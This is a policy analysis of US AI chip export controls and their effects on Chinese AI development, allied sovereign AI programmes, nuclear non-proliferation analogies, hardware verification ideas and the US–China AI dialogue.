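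There is little sign that a shortage of computing power has made Chinese research faster overall. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that their work had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked computing power. Moonshot agreed to pay about half the total price of its Indonesian deal in advance, when 15 per cent is typical, so it evidently valued more chips highly.

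### Talent, distillation and foreign chips

Chinese researchers were already strong before the broad controls. According to Chan, they made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some worked in the United States. Chinese developers also publish detailed reports, so one company's advance quickly helps the others. Zhipu, for example, has adopted DeepSeek's method for relating words. These researchers and reports would have helped Chinese developers with or without the controls.

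Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. But people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, which suggests that distillation had been helping them.

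Distillation can help explain why Chinese models stay close behind American ones, since a developer can't learn from a rival's model before gaining access to it. It is less useful for catching up completely. Chan told VOA that distillation mainly affects the later stages of training, which refine a model for particular tasks. The first stage, pretraining, builds the model's basic abilities and needs the most compute.

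Chinese developers have mostly used Nvidia chips for that stage, and many trained their models in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Without these chips, talented researchers could have tested far fewer ideas. No study separates the effects of talent, published research, distillation and foreign chips, but the evidence that access to Nvidia chips explains China's progress is at least as strong as the evidence that scarcity led to it by making developers more efficient.

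### Controls with large gaps

IFP estimates that smuggled and rented chips supplied 46 per cent of China's compute before the November rule, and ChinaTalk estimates 52 per cent. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence of what tight controls would do. It does count against the controls as the United States wrote and enforced them, since they did not keep Chinese developers more than months behind.

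Tighter controls alone might not have produced a gap of several years. Chinese companies have less money for chips. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on data centres and equipment in 2025 alone. China would probably have had less compute than the United States without any controls, and its developers stayed close to their American rivals despite having less.

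The gaps may have weakened the incentive to use Chinese chips, as the theory discussed earlier suggested. As long as Moonshot could rent Nvidia chips abroad, it had little need to train its models on Huawei's. After the November rule, it reportedly planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. But more demand will not quickly produce more chips, because SMIC is already running at 98 per cent of capacity. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the newest chips.

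Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but possibly to speed up China's chip industry later. The models of 2027 will be a better test of the near-term slowdown than anything so far. But if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether their developers lacked compute or could no longer learn as much from American models.

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may give clearer evidence of how good Chinese chips are. The company is reportedly training it on Huawei's chips, after failing to train an earlier model on them. If V5 comes close to the best American models, it will show that Chinese chips are good enough for the largest training runs, although China could still have too few of them.

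## How allies and other countries respond to American terms of access

The November 2026 rule on remote access targets Chinese companies, but the data centres it regulates are in other countries, many of them friendly to the United States. These countries buy most of their advanced AI chips from American companies. If the United States attaches conditions, they can accept the conditions, try to build their own AI, or turn to Chinese suppliers. Most have so far accepted while spending heavily on national AI programmes that still run on American chips.

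### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that exporting advanced chips or models anywhere, even to a close ally, increases the risk that China will obtain them. It also accepted that other countries need chips to benefit from AI, and that American developers may need to build data centres abroad. The rule therefore required a licence for exports to every country, but relaxed the requirement for some destinations.

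| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
| Middle | Most other countries | A national cap on chips from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Restricted | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Existing strict controls |

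Rhodium Group gives the cap for each middle-group country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as 790 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for 15,832 units, so the cap is equal to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

A government could double its cap by reaching an agreement with the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. A company such as G42, from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could also apply for its own approval. It had to make security commitments that inspectors could verify and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. If approved, its purchases would not count towards the national cap. Small orders needed only a notice to BIS.

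The exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A Polish firm with a data centre in Germany would not have qualified for Germany's exemption, because Poland was in the middle group.

One of the main European objections to the rule was that it treated EU countries differently, putting 17 of the 27 in the middle group. In the European Parliament's debate *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members complained that this divided the single market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* had already argued, on the day the United States adopted the rule, that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. Some European researchers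 feared the rule would derail plans to train models on the EU's supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

Malta and Latvia were unlikely to need 50,000 H100s by 2027, so some governments probably cared more about their ranking than about the cap. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, made a similar point about Singapore, noting that the rule placed this trusted American partner in the same group as Yemen.

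Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from American partners.

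In May 2026 Congress's audit office concluded that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). BIS formally repealed most of the original rule on 19 November 2026. The episode shows that tiers cause resentment, but no country ever faced an enforced cap, so it is unclear whether the tiers would have pushed any government towards developing its own chips or buying Chinese ones.

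### Licences for five countries

On the day it repealed the Diffusion Rule, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It reviews applications case by case, and WilmerHale notes that BIS may add more countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or owned by a company that is, do not need a licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

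In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said the four Asian countries were chosen because they had been major hubs for chips bound for China or rented by Chinese developers. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to the White House. Fedasiuk called Brazil "the outlier". Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that Washington cited the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and Huawei's cloud business there, but did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips.

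The new policy also pressures governments. When BIS reviews an application, it considers the country's export controls and how much its authorities cooperate with the United States. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, limits on other kinds of chip or a lower status in the American export system, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

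The first responses were mostly cooperative. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could help American officials carry out checks, although it does not enforce other countries' export controls. He expected to manage the loss of trade passing through Singapore, and was more concerned about local companies that use the chips. In 2025 Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its revenue in Singapore, but companies there used only 1 per cent of the chips (HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*).

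Malaysia has more to lose. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that data centres and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, assuming a six-month disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, nevertheless said, "We will comply." The government also promised to tell data centres not to serve firms on the American blacklist.

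Indonesia said it was reviewing the US rule on AI chip exports and was open to technical talks, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. Brazil set up a task force, led by two ministers, to measure the rule's effect. Brazilian officials had not ruled out challenging the rule, but it caused little alarm in the government, which recognised how much the United States controls the supply of these chips (Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*).

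These statements date from the first ten days, when each government still hoped for easy licences and BIS was accepting comments on the rule. They are good evidence that these four governments saw no quick substitute for American chips, but little evidence of what the governments will fund over the next decade.

The exemption for American companies could cause more lasting resentment. A Brazilian cloud provider has to apply for a licence for each purchase and wait, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring the same chips into Brazil without one. ABES, the Brazilian software association, says this may create unequal competition. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects the rule to affect firms that rent from an American cloud less than telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects that want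 to own their chips.

The licences therefore make it easier to depend on an American company than to own American hardware. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts the security argument for the rule but still thinks the rule limits Brazil's technological sovereignty.

### Selling complete American systems

The Trump administration has also tried to keep other countries on American technology by selling them more of it. In July 2025 the president signed an order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". The Internet Governance Project describes the order as a shift from restriction towards dominance of the world market. The order invites groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and guarantees. One stated aim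 is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries.

The packages still have to comply with export controls. A Malaysian company that buys one may therefore need a licence for the chips, even though another part of the American government helped arrange the sale.

The Gulf agreements, made two months before the order, are a better test of what this approach can achieve. When Trump visited the region in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and most of the rest for American companies. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres and to align its security rules with American ones. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, and Nvidia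 agreed to sell it 18,000 of its newest chips in a first phase.

The Commerce Department did not license the sales until November 2025, when it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, each company could buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is more than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country, but only about a third of the chips that G42 was reportedly due to receive each year.

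Authorised chips have not necessarily arrived. Microsoft gave firmer figures in November 2025, when it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these would equal about 26,000 H100s. Microsoft, an American company, owns the chips and can serve Emirati customers without giving the UAE control of the hardware.

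When the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that separate deals with dozens of countries would lead to either lopsided bargains or a backlog of licences. G42 and Humain's six-month wait for licences supports the concern about a backlog. Whether the bargain was lopsided depends on how much the promised investment is worth to the United States and how well the security conditions work.

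The UAE is also the clearest case of a country moving away from Chinese suppliers to meet American terms. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. It reportedly agreed to remove the equipment and sell the investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. But the UAE had unusual bargaining power because it could offer large amounts of money and electricity. A poorer country might accept the same conditions and receive far fewer chips.

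### National programmes and their motives

Many governments now describe their AI programmes as "sovereign", but their aims differ. The table lists the main commitments and the group in which the Diffusion Rule placed each country.

| Country or bloc | Group in 2025 | Main commitment | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10 members favoured, 17 in the middle | A target of €200 billion in public and private investment, February 2025 | Competitiveness, shared computing power, technological sovereignty |
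| France | Favoured | €109 billion of mostly private investment, February 2025 | Keeping up with the United States and China |
| India | Middle | 104 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, March 2024 | Cheap computing power for start-ups, models for Indian languages |
| South Korea | Favoured | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) in the 2026 budget | Economic growth, Korean models |
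| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Middle | The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain, May 2025 | Income after oil, models for Arabic |

The amounts are not directly comparable because South Korea's figure is one year of government spending, while France's is the total that investors have announced, including €30 to €50 billion from the UAE.

Fear of an American cut-off cannot have started most of these programmes. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, France published a national strategy in 2018, and India approved its programme ten months before the Diffusion Rule. Brazil announced a plan worth 23 billion reais in July 2024, more than two years before it needed licences. Governments had many other reasons to spend more in 2025, including the success of ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

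France and South Korea made some of the largest commitments even though the rule exempted them, which suggests that American limits were not the main motive. If they had been, countries in the middle tier should have expanded their programmes more than favoured ones. The comparison is imperfect because favoured countries tend to be richer and may have feared that a later president would downgrade them.

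The programmes also rely on American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and largest companies. The EU wants to build several "gigafactories", very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Just one would have needed twice as many chips as the basic cap allowed a middle-group country, so the EU's plan for technological sovereignty depended on generous access to American hardware. A government that mainly feared a cut-off would be unlikely to spend so much on American chips unless it saw no alternative or wanted to stock up.

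There is better evidence that this fear affects some decisions within the programmes. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. The case concerned ordinary software, but it gave European officials a specific example in arguing for their own cloud and AI services.

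Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American unpredictability gives allies and middle powers good reason to diversify their suppliers, and links that unpredictability to the growth of sovereign AI. The motive is plausible, but the article does not show that any government increased its budget because of it.

The United States limited foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, after all the commitments in the table had been made, so the limits could have enlarged or redirected these programmes but not started them. The limits eased within weeks, so governments had little time to change their budgets, but they saw that access to a model can stop suddenly. If officials cited the interruption to justify a new contract or budget, that would be much stronger evidence of its effect than general calls for sovereignty, which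 were common before it.

### Data centres and independence

A national data centre full of Nvidia chips gives a country some protection, because the chips keep working if the United States stops selling new ones. A country that rents an American model could lose access in a day. Suppose a country owns 100,000 chips, bought evenly over five years, and each lasts five years. If imports stop, it loses 20,000 chips a year and still has 60,000 after two years.

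| Arrangement | If the United States cuts off access |
|---|---|
| Using an American company's private model | The service can stop at once |
| Renting American cloud computers inside the country | The service can stop at once |
| Owning a data centre with American chips | Existing chips keep working, but the country cannot easily replace or add to them |
| Running an open-weight model on those chips | The model also keeps working, but the country may not get the next version |
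| Using locally designed chips made in Taiwan | Supply may stop if the factory uses American tools |

Real independence would require a country to make its own chips, which is much harder than building a data centre. The EU passed a law in 2023 to expand its chip industry and aims to make 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030. In 2025 the EU's auditors reported that the European Commission forecast a share of only 11.7 per cent for 2030.

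The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia needs to build its best chips. The United States would therefore harm its own industry if it cut South Korea off. This mutual dependence may protect South Korea better than a large stock of Nvidia chips would.

South Korea's programme to develop its own AI models shows how difficult independence is even in software. The government selected five teams in August 2025. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model used a component from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

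### Chinese chips and open-weight models abroad

Few governments have adopted Chinese AI chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The Ascends would have provided less computing power than the same number of H100s.

Two obstacles help explain why more countries have not switched from Nvidia to Huawei. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. The United States has also threatened to penalise buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, with penalties that include prison terms and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Countries may therefore be staying with Nvidia partly because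 they have no practical alternative, and some could switch if Huawei's output grows.

Chinese models have spread much further. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than for any other family of models. Many of these versions may have few users, so the figure measures developers' interest better than everyday use.

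Price and openness can explain much of the use of Chinese models abroad, even without American restrictions. In Luong's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on a combined benchmark index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (small pieces of text) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme used Qwen for a version of its South-East Asian language model, after basing earlier versions on open-weight models from Meta and Google. It could still download the American models, so losing access to them does not explain the choice.

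A country can also combine Chinese models with American chips. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on China's Qwen, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. American conditions had stopped G42 from using Chinese hardware but not Chinese models.

Complete denial of access seems to have a stronger effect. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Belarus, Cuba or Russia. Microsoft estimated that in 2025 DeepSeek had about half of the chatbot market in Belarus and Cuba and over 40 per cent in Russia, much more than in most countries where people could choose freely. The three governments also have political reasons to prefer a Chinese supplier, so lack of access may not explain the whole difference.

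## How far nuclear evidence applies to AI

Most countries that depend on American chips have so far accepted American conditions, much as most countries that depended on American aid and protection did not seek nuclear weapons after 1976. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that change both the benefit of a domestic programme and the effect of restrictions.

### Differences between the technologies

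A country without serious enemies loses little by not having nuclear weapons, but its banks, hospitals and factories still want AI. Losing access to AI gives even a safe country a reason to seek a substitute, which makes controls more likely to provoke a programme in AI than in nuclear weapons. The nuclear findings that apply best to AI are therefore about power stations. In India and Sweden, the supply available from abroad influenced what engineers built at home. India finished a Canadian reactor by itself after Canada left, while Sweden gave up reactors suited to making plutonium partly because the United States offered a cheaper kind.

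Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies develop most AI and buy most of the chips. A company usually wants the best chip at a reasonable price and gains little from national independence, so controls are less likely to provoke a push for independence while companies can still buy American chips and are free to choose them. Beijing removed that freedom when it limited purchases of the H200. Private ownership also makes threats less effective. Miller's condition that the penalty must outweigh the benefit still applies, but a listed company may bear the penalty while the state gains a home industry.

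A nuclear programme produces no weapon until it is nearly finished, whereas a partly successful chip programme still produces usable chips. In the earlier worked example, a ban on chips and tools meant that the home chip took eight years and the state would lose 10 by building it. Suppose the programme also produces weaker chips worth 3 a year from the fifth year to the eighth. These add 12, so the state would now gain 2 from the programme and chooses to build.

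Delay also harms an AI programme more than a weapons programme. A simple bomb can still deter an enemy if it arrives ten years late, but a chip delayed that long has to compete with much better foreign ones. The finding that a cut-off can slow a determined state without stopping it, as in Britain, therefore matters more for AI than it did for weapons. However, AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, or any other act that marks the point at which a programme becomes unacceptable. American nuclear law, by contrast, penalises particular acts, such as trading in enrichment equipment outside international safeguards, so a government can tell what to avoid.

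AI models are harder to verify than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because nobody can be sure how many copies of a model exist. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI is software and spreads so quickly that leads disappear within months. He cites a 2025 index in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Because of its date, the index cannot show what the tighter rules of late 2026 will do.

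Because AI models are easy to copy, a country that loses access to one can often download another instead of training its own. Controls on models are therefore less likely to either provoke or prevent AI programmes. Chips and chipmaking tools are more like nuclear equipment. Kroenig's finding that enrichment and reprocessing plants matter more than reactors supports prioritising controls on chipmaking tools over controls on chips. Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that such controls can become less effective as ordinary engineering improves.

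AI has no counterpart to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that accepts American terms gains no lasting right to chips and no assurance that its rivals are holding back, so it has more reason to build its own supply. The nuclear evidence on assurances is the part that applies best to AI. Iran and North Korea had written agreements and the promised benefits still stopped, while most countries that need American chips have no such agreement.

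### Threats against China and smaller countries

China differs from the states that Miller thinks sanctions deterred. It relied heavily on American chips but not on American protection, and it was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the broad chip controls. Sanctions rarely stopped nuclear programmes that were already running, so pressure is unlikely to reverse China's pursuit of self-sufficiency. China also has no assurance of relief, because the controls cover the whole country and Washington has not said what Beijing could do to have them lifted.

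A threat can still work when the demand is narrower, as the 2018 ban on ZTE did. The United States lifted the ban when the company complied, so it came much closer to meeting Miller's conditions than a permanent control on a whole country does.

Smaller countries fit the theory better. Most have no advanced chip industry, many trade heavily with the United States, and some rely on American protection. But Washington wants them to keep chips away from Chinese companies and avoid Huawei's processors, not to give up AI. Miller's results give some reason to expect that threats will deter chip transfers and the use of Huawei's processors, but no reason to expect that they will deter national AI programmes, which Washington encourages if they run on American technology.

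Even this narrower deterrence may not last. Coe argued that Soviet cooperation strengthened American pressure on nuclear programmes, but in AI the other great power, China, is a competing supplier. If Huawei begins to export chips in quantity, the threat of penalties may deter less.

Assurance matters for AI too. Malaysia and Singapore have both offered to cooperate but still need licences. If Washington grants the licences promptly, other governments will see that cooperation brings benefits. If it delays or refuses them, a country that complies will be little better off than one that doesn't.

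### The Baruch Plan

The United States first tried to combine nuclear restrictions with rewards in 1946, before any other country had a bomb. That June, its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect the rest and spread the peaceful benefits. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their vetoes to protect violators from punishment.

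The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and a system of control later. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons from these negotiations for other powerful technologies. They find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be weak or cynical. They also warn that secrecy can do harm.

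The order of concessions was a major obstacle to agreement. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had already given the Soviet bomb high priority, so a different order might also have failed. But the order of concessions would be a problem again if Washington asked China to open its data centres now in return for chips later.

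### Trading access for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, *Chips for Peace*, is less ambitious because it starts with the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other countries, and coordinate chip controls to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread civil nuclear technology.

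Sharing the benefits would give countries something to lose by breaking the rules, as American fuel did in Taiwan. But India's first nuclear device used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, and chips are at least as hard to confine to approved uses. The same processor can train both a medical model and one that helps with cyberattacks. The members could reduce this risk by sharing access to finished models instead of chips, but the recipients would then be more dependent and easier to cut off.

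*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar exchange between two rivals. Each rival keeps the benefits of deploying a new technology, but both bear the risks. The trailing rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside party enforces the pact, so each side must expect to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

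A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers that are not theirs, shows why a small gap is a problem. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the laggard, the risk of an accident during the race costs it 20, and the leader's discoveries are worth 30. If *p* is the laggard's chance of winning, it keeps the pact as long as

30 ≥ 100*p* − 20

which means that *p* can be no higher than 50 per cent. A laggard with a 40 per cent chance holds back. But if the shared discoveries raise its chance to 55 per cent, it breaks the pact, and the leader then faces a stronger competitor than before. A very large gap creates a different problem, because a leader that expects to win easily has little reason to pay the laggard to stop.

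Much therefore depends on what the leader shares. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that Stafford and Trager treat knowledge as a single amount, when its nature and the way it is shared also matter. A method for testing whether a model is dangerous might lower the risk without making the laggard much faster, whereas a better training method would lower the risk but also make the laggard much faster. American developers may have little knowledge about models left to trade, because Chinese developers already learn a great deal from published research and distillation. Chips would be a more valuable offer, but also a more dangerous one if the pact failed.

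Restriction without any reward could make a laggard less careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile, but that a capable laggard in a very hostile rivalry may not wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. The experimental results came from exploratory analyses of a game, so they are weak evidence about governments. If the pattern holds for states, controls could both slow Chinese AI and make it less safe.

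### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares AI chips to enriched uranium and proposes different policies for terrorists and for rival states. Its non-proliferation measures, such as tracking chips and protecting model weights from theft, are mainly meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors".

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence between rival states called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain decisive superiority through AI, others could sabotage its project. They might first interfere secretly with its training runs, then attack its data centres if that failed. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to stop it.

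Critics of the idea, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can recognise. Under the AI version, a state would have to strike first, and it might not know how far its rival had got. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competition in AI research, assumes that a developer's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A state that waited for clear evidence could therefore act too late, but acting sooner would risk attacking a harmless project.

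Better information about rivals' capabilities would not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that it may lead states to compete less dangerously if they learn they are far apart, but to take more risks if they learn they are close.

Using force can also make a programme harder to monitor, as when the 2025 attacks on Iran ended inspections of its most sensitive material. Attacks on data centres could similarly lead a government to hide or scatter its AI work. They also would not eliminate a trained model if anyone had kept a copy elsewhere.

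### What an AI guarantee would promise

An AI counterpart to a nuclear guarantee would have to promise continued access as well as protection. The United States might promise to keep supplying chips and models to a partner country during a political dispute, to give long notice of any change, and to help defend the partner against attacks that use AI. The partner might promise in return to keep chips away from China and accept limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI work.

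The country could not verify what a future president would do, but it could inspect a stock of chips and a copy of a model's weights held on its own territory. These are the closest equivalent to the American troops that reassure allies. Its engineers could count the chips, run the model offline, and test whether either needed a licence that might expire. An American law requiring Congress to approve any cut-off would also make the promise harder to break.

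The United States would find it harder to verify the other side's restraint in AI than in nuclear programmes. Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and concludes that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed. Power use and heat can reveal a large data centre, but they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Software has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Chips that reliably count their own calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

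Some of these mechanisms would also weaken the guarantee. In one design, each chip would contain 10,000 small security circuits with fewer than 40,000 transistors each. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, they would take up less than

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the total. The circuits would track an allowance that falls with each authorised calculation. If only the United States could renew the allowance, it could disable chips that another country already owned. That country would lose most of the protection that owning the chips now provides.

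The two governments could share control of renewals, or choose hardware that records misuse without switching anything off. Ansari recommends a standard like the IAEA's, under which equipment must reveal tampering but need not make it impossible. Chatham House argues more generally that an AI system is harder to circumvent or corrupt if no single actor controls every layer.

### The US–China dialogue

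Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss the risks of AI, but have not traded access for restraint. Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session during trade talks in the United States in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

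Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

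In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. China wants the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

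In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session would be on 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced any results from it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military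 SI*. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The United States tightened its limits on chips and remote access in the same week. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI. In May Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Keeping the subjects apart may make talks easier, but it also means that China's access to chips does not depend on whether it agrees to safety measures. So far the dialogue is more like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.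 The hotline, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit either side's weapons.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposes a more demanding subject for talks, the steps developers must take before they release a system. Shared requirements could reassure each government that the other was not gaining speed by neglecting safety. Washington would not have to sell any chips, but each side would need a way to check that the other's companies were complying.
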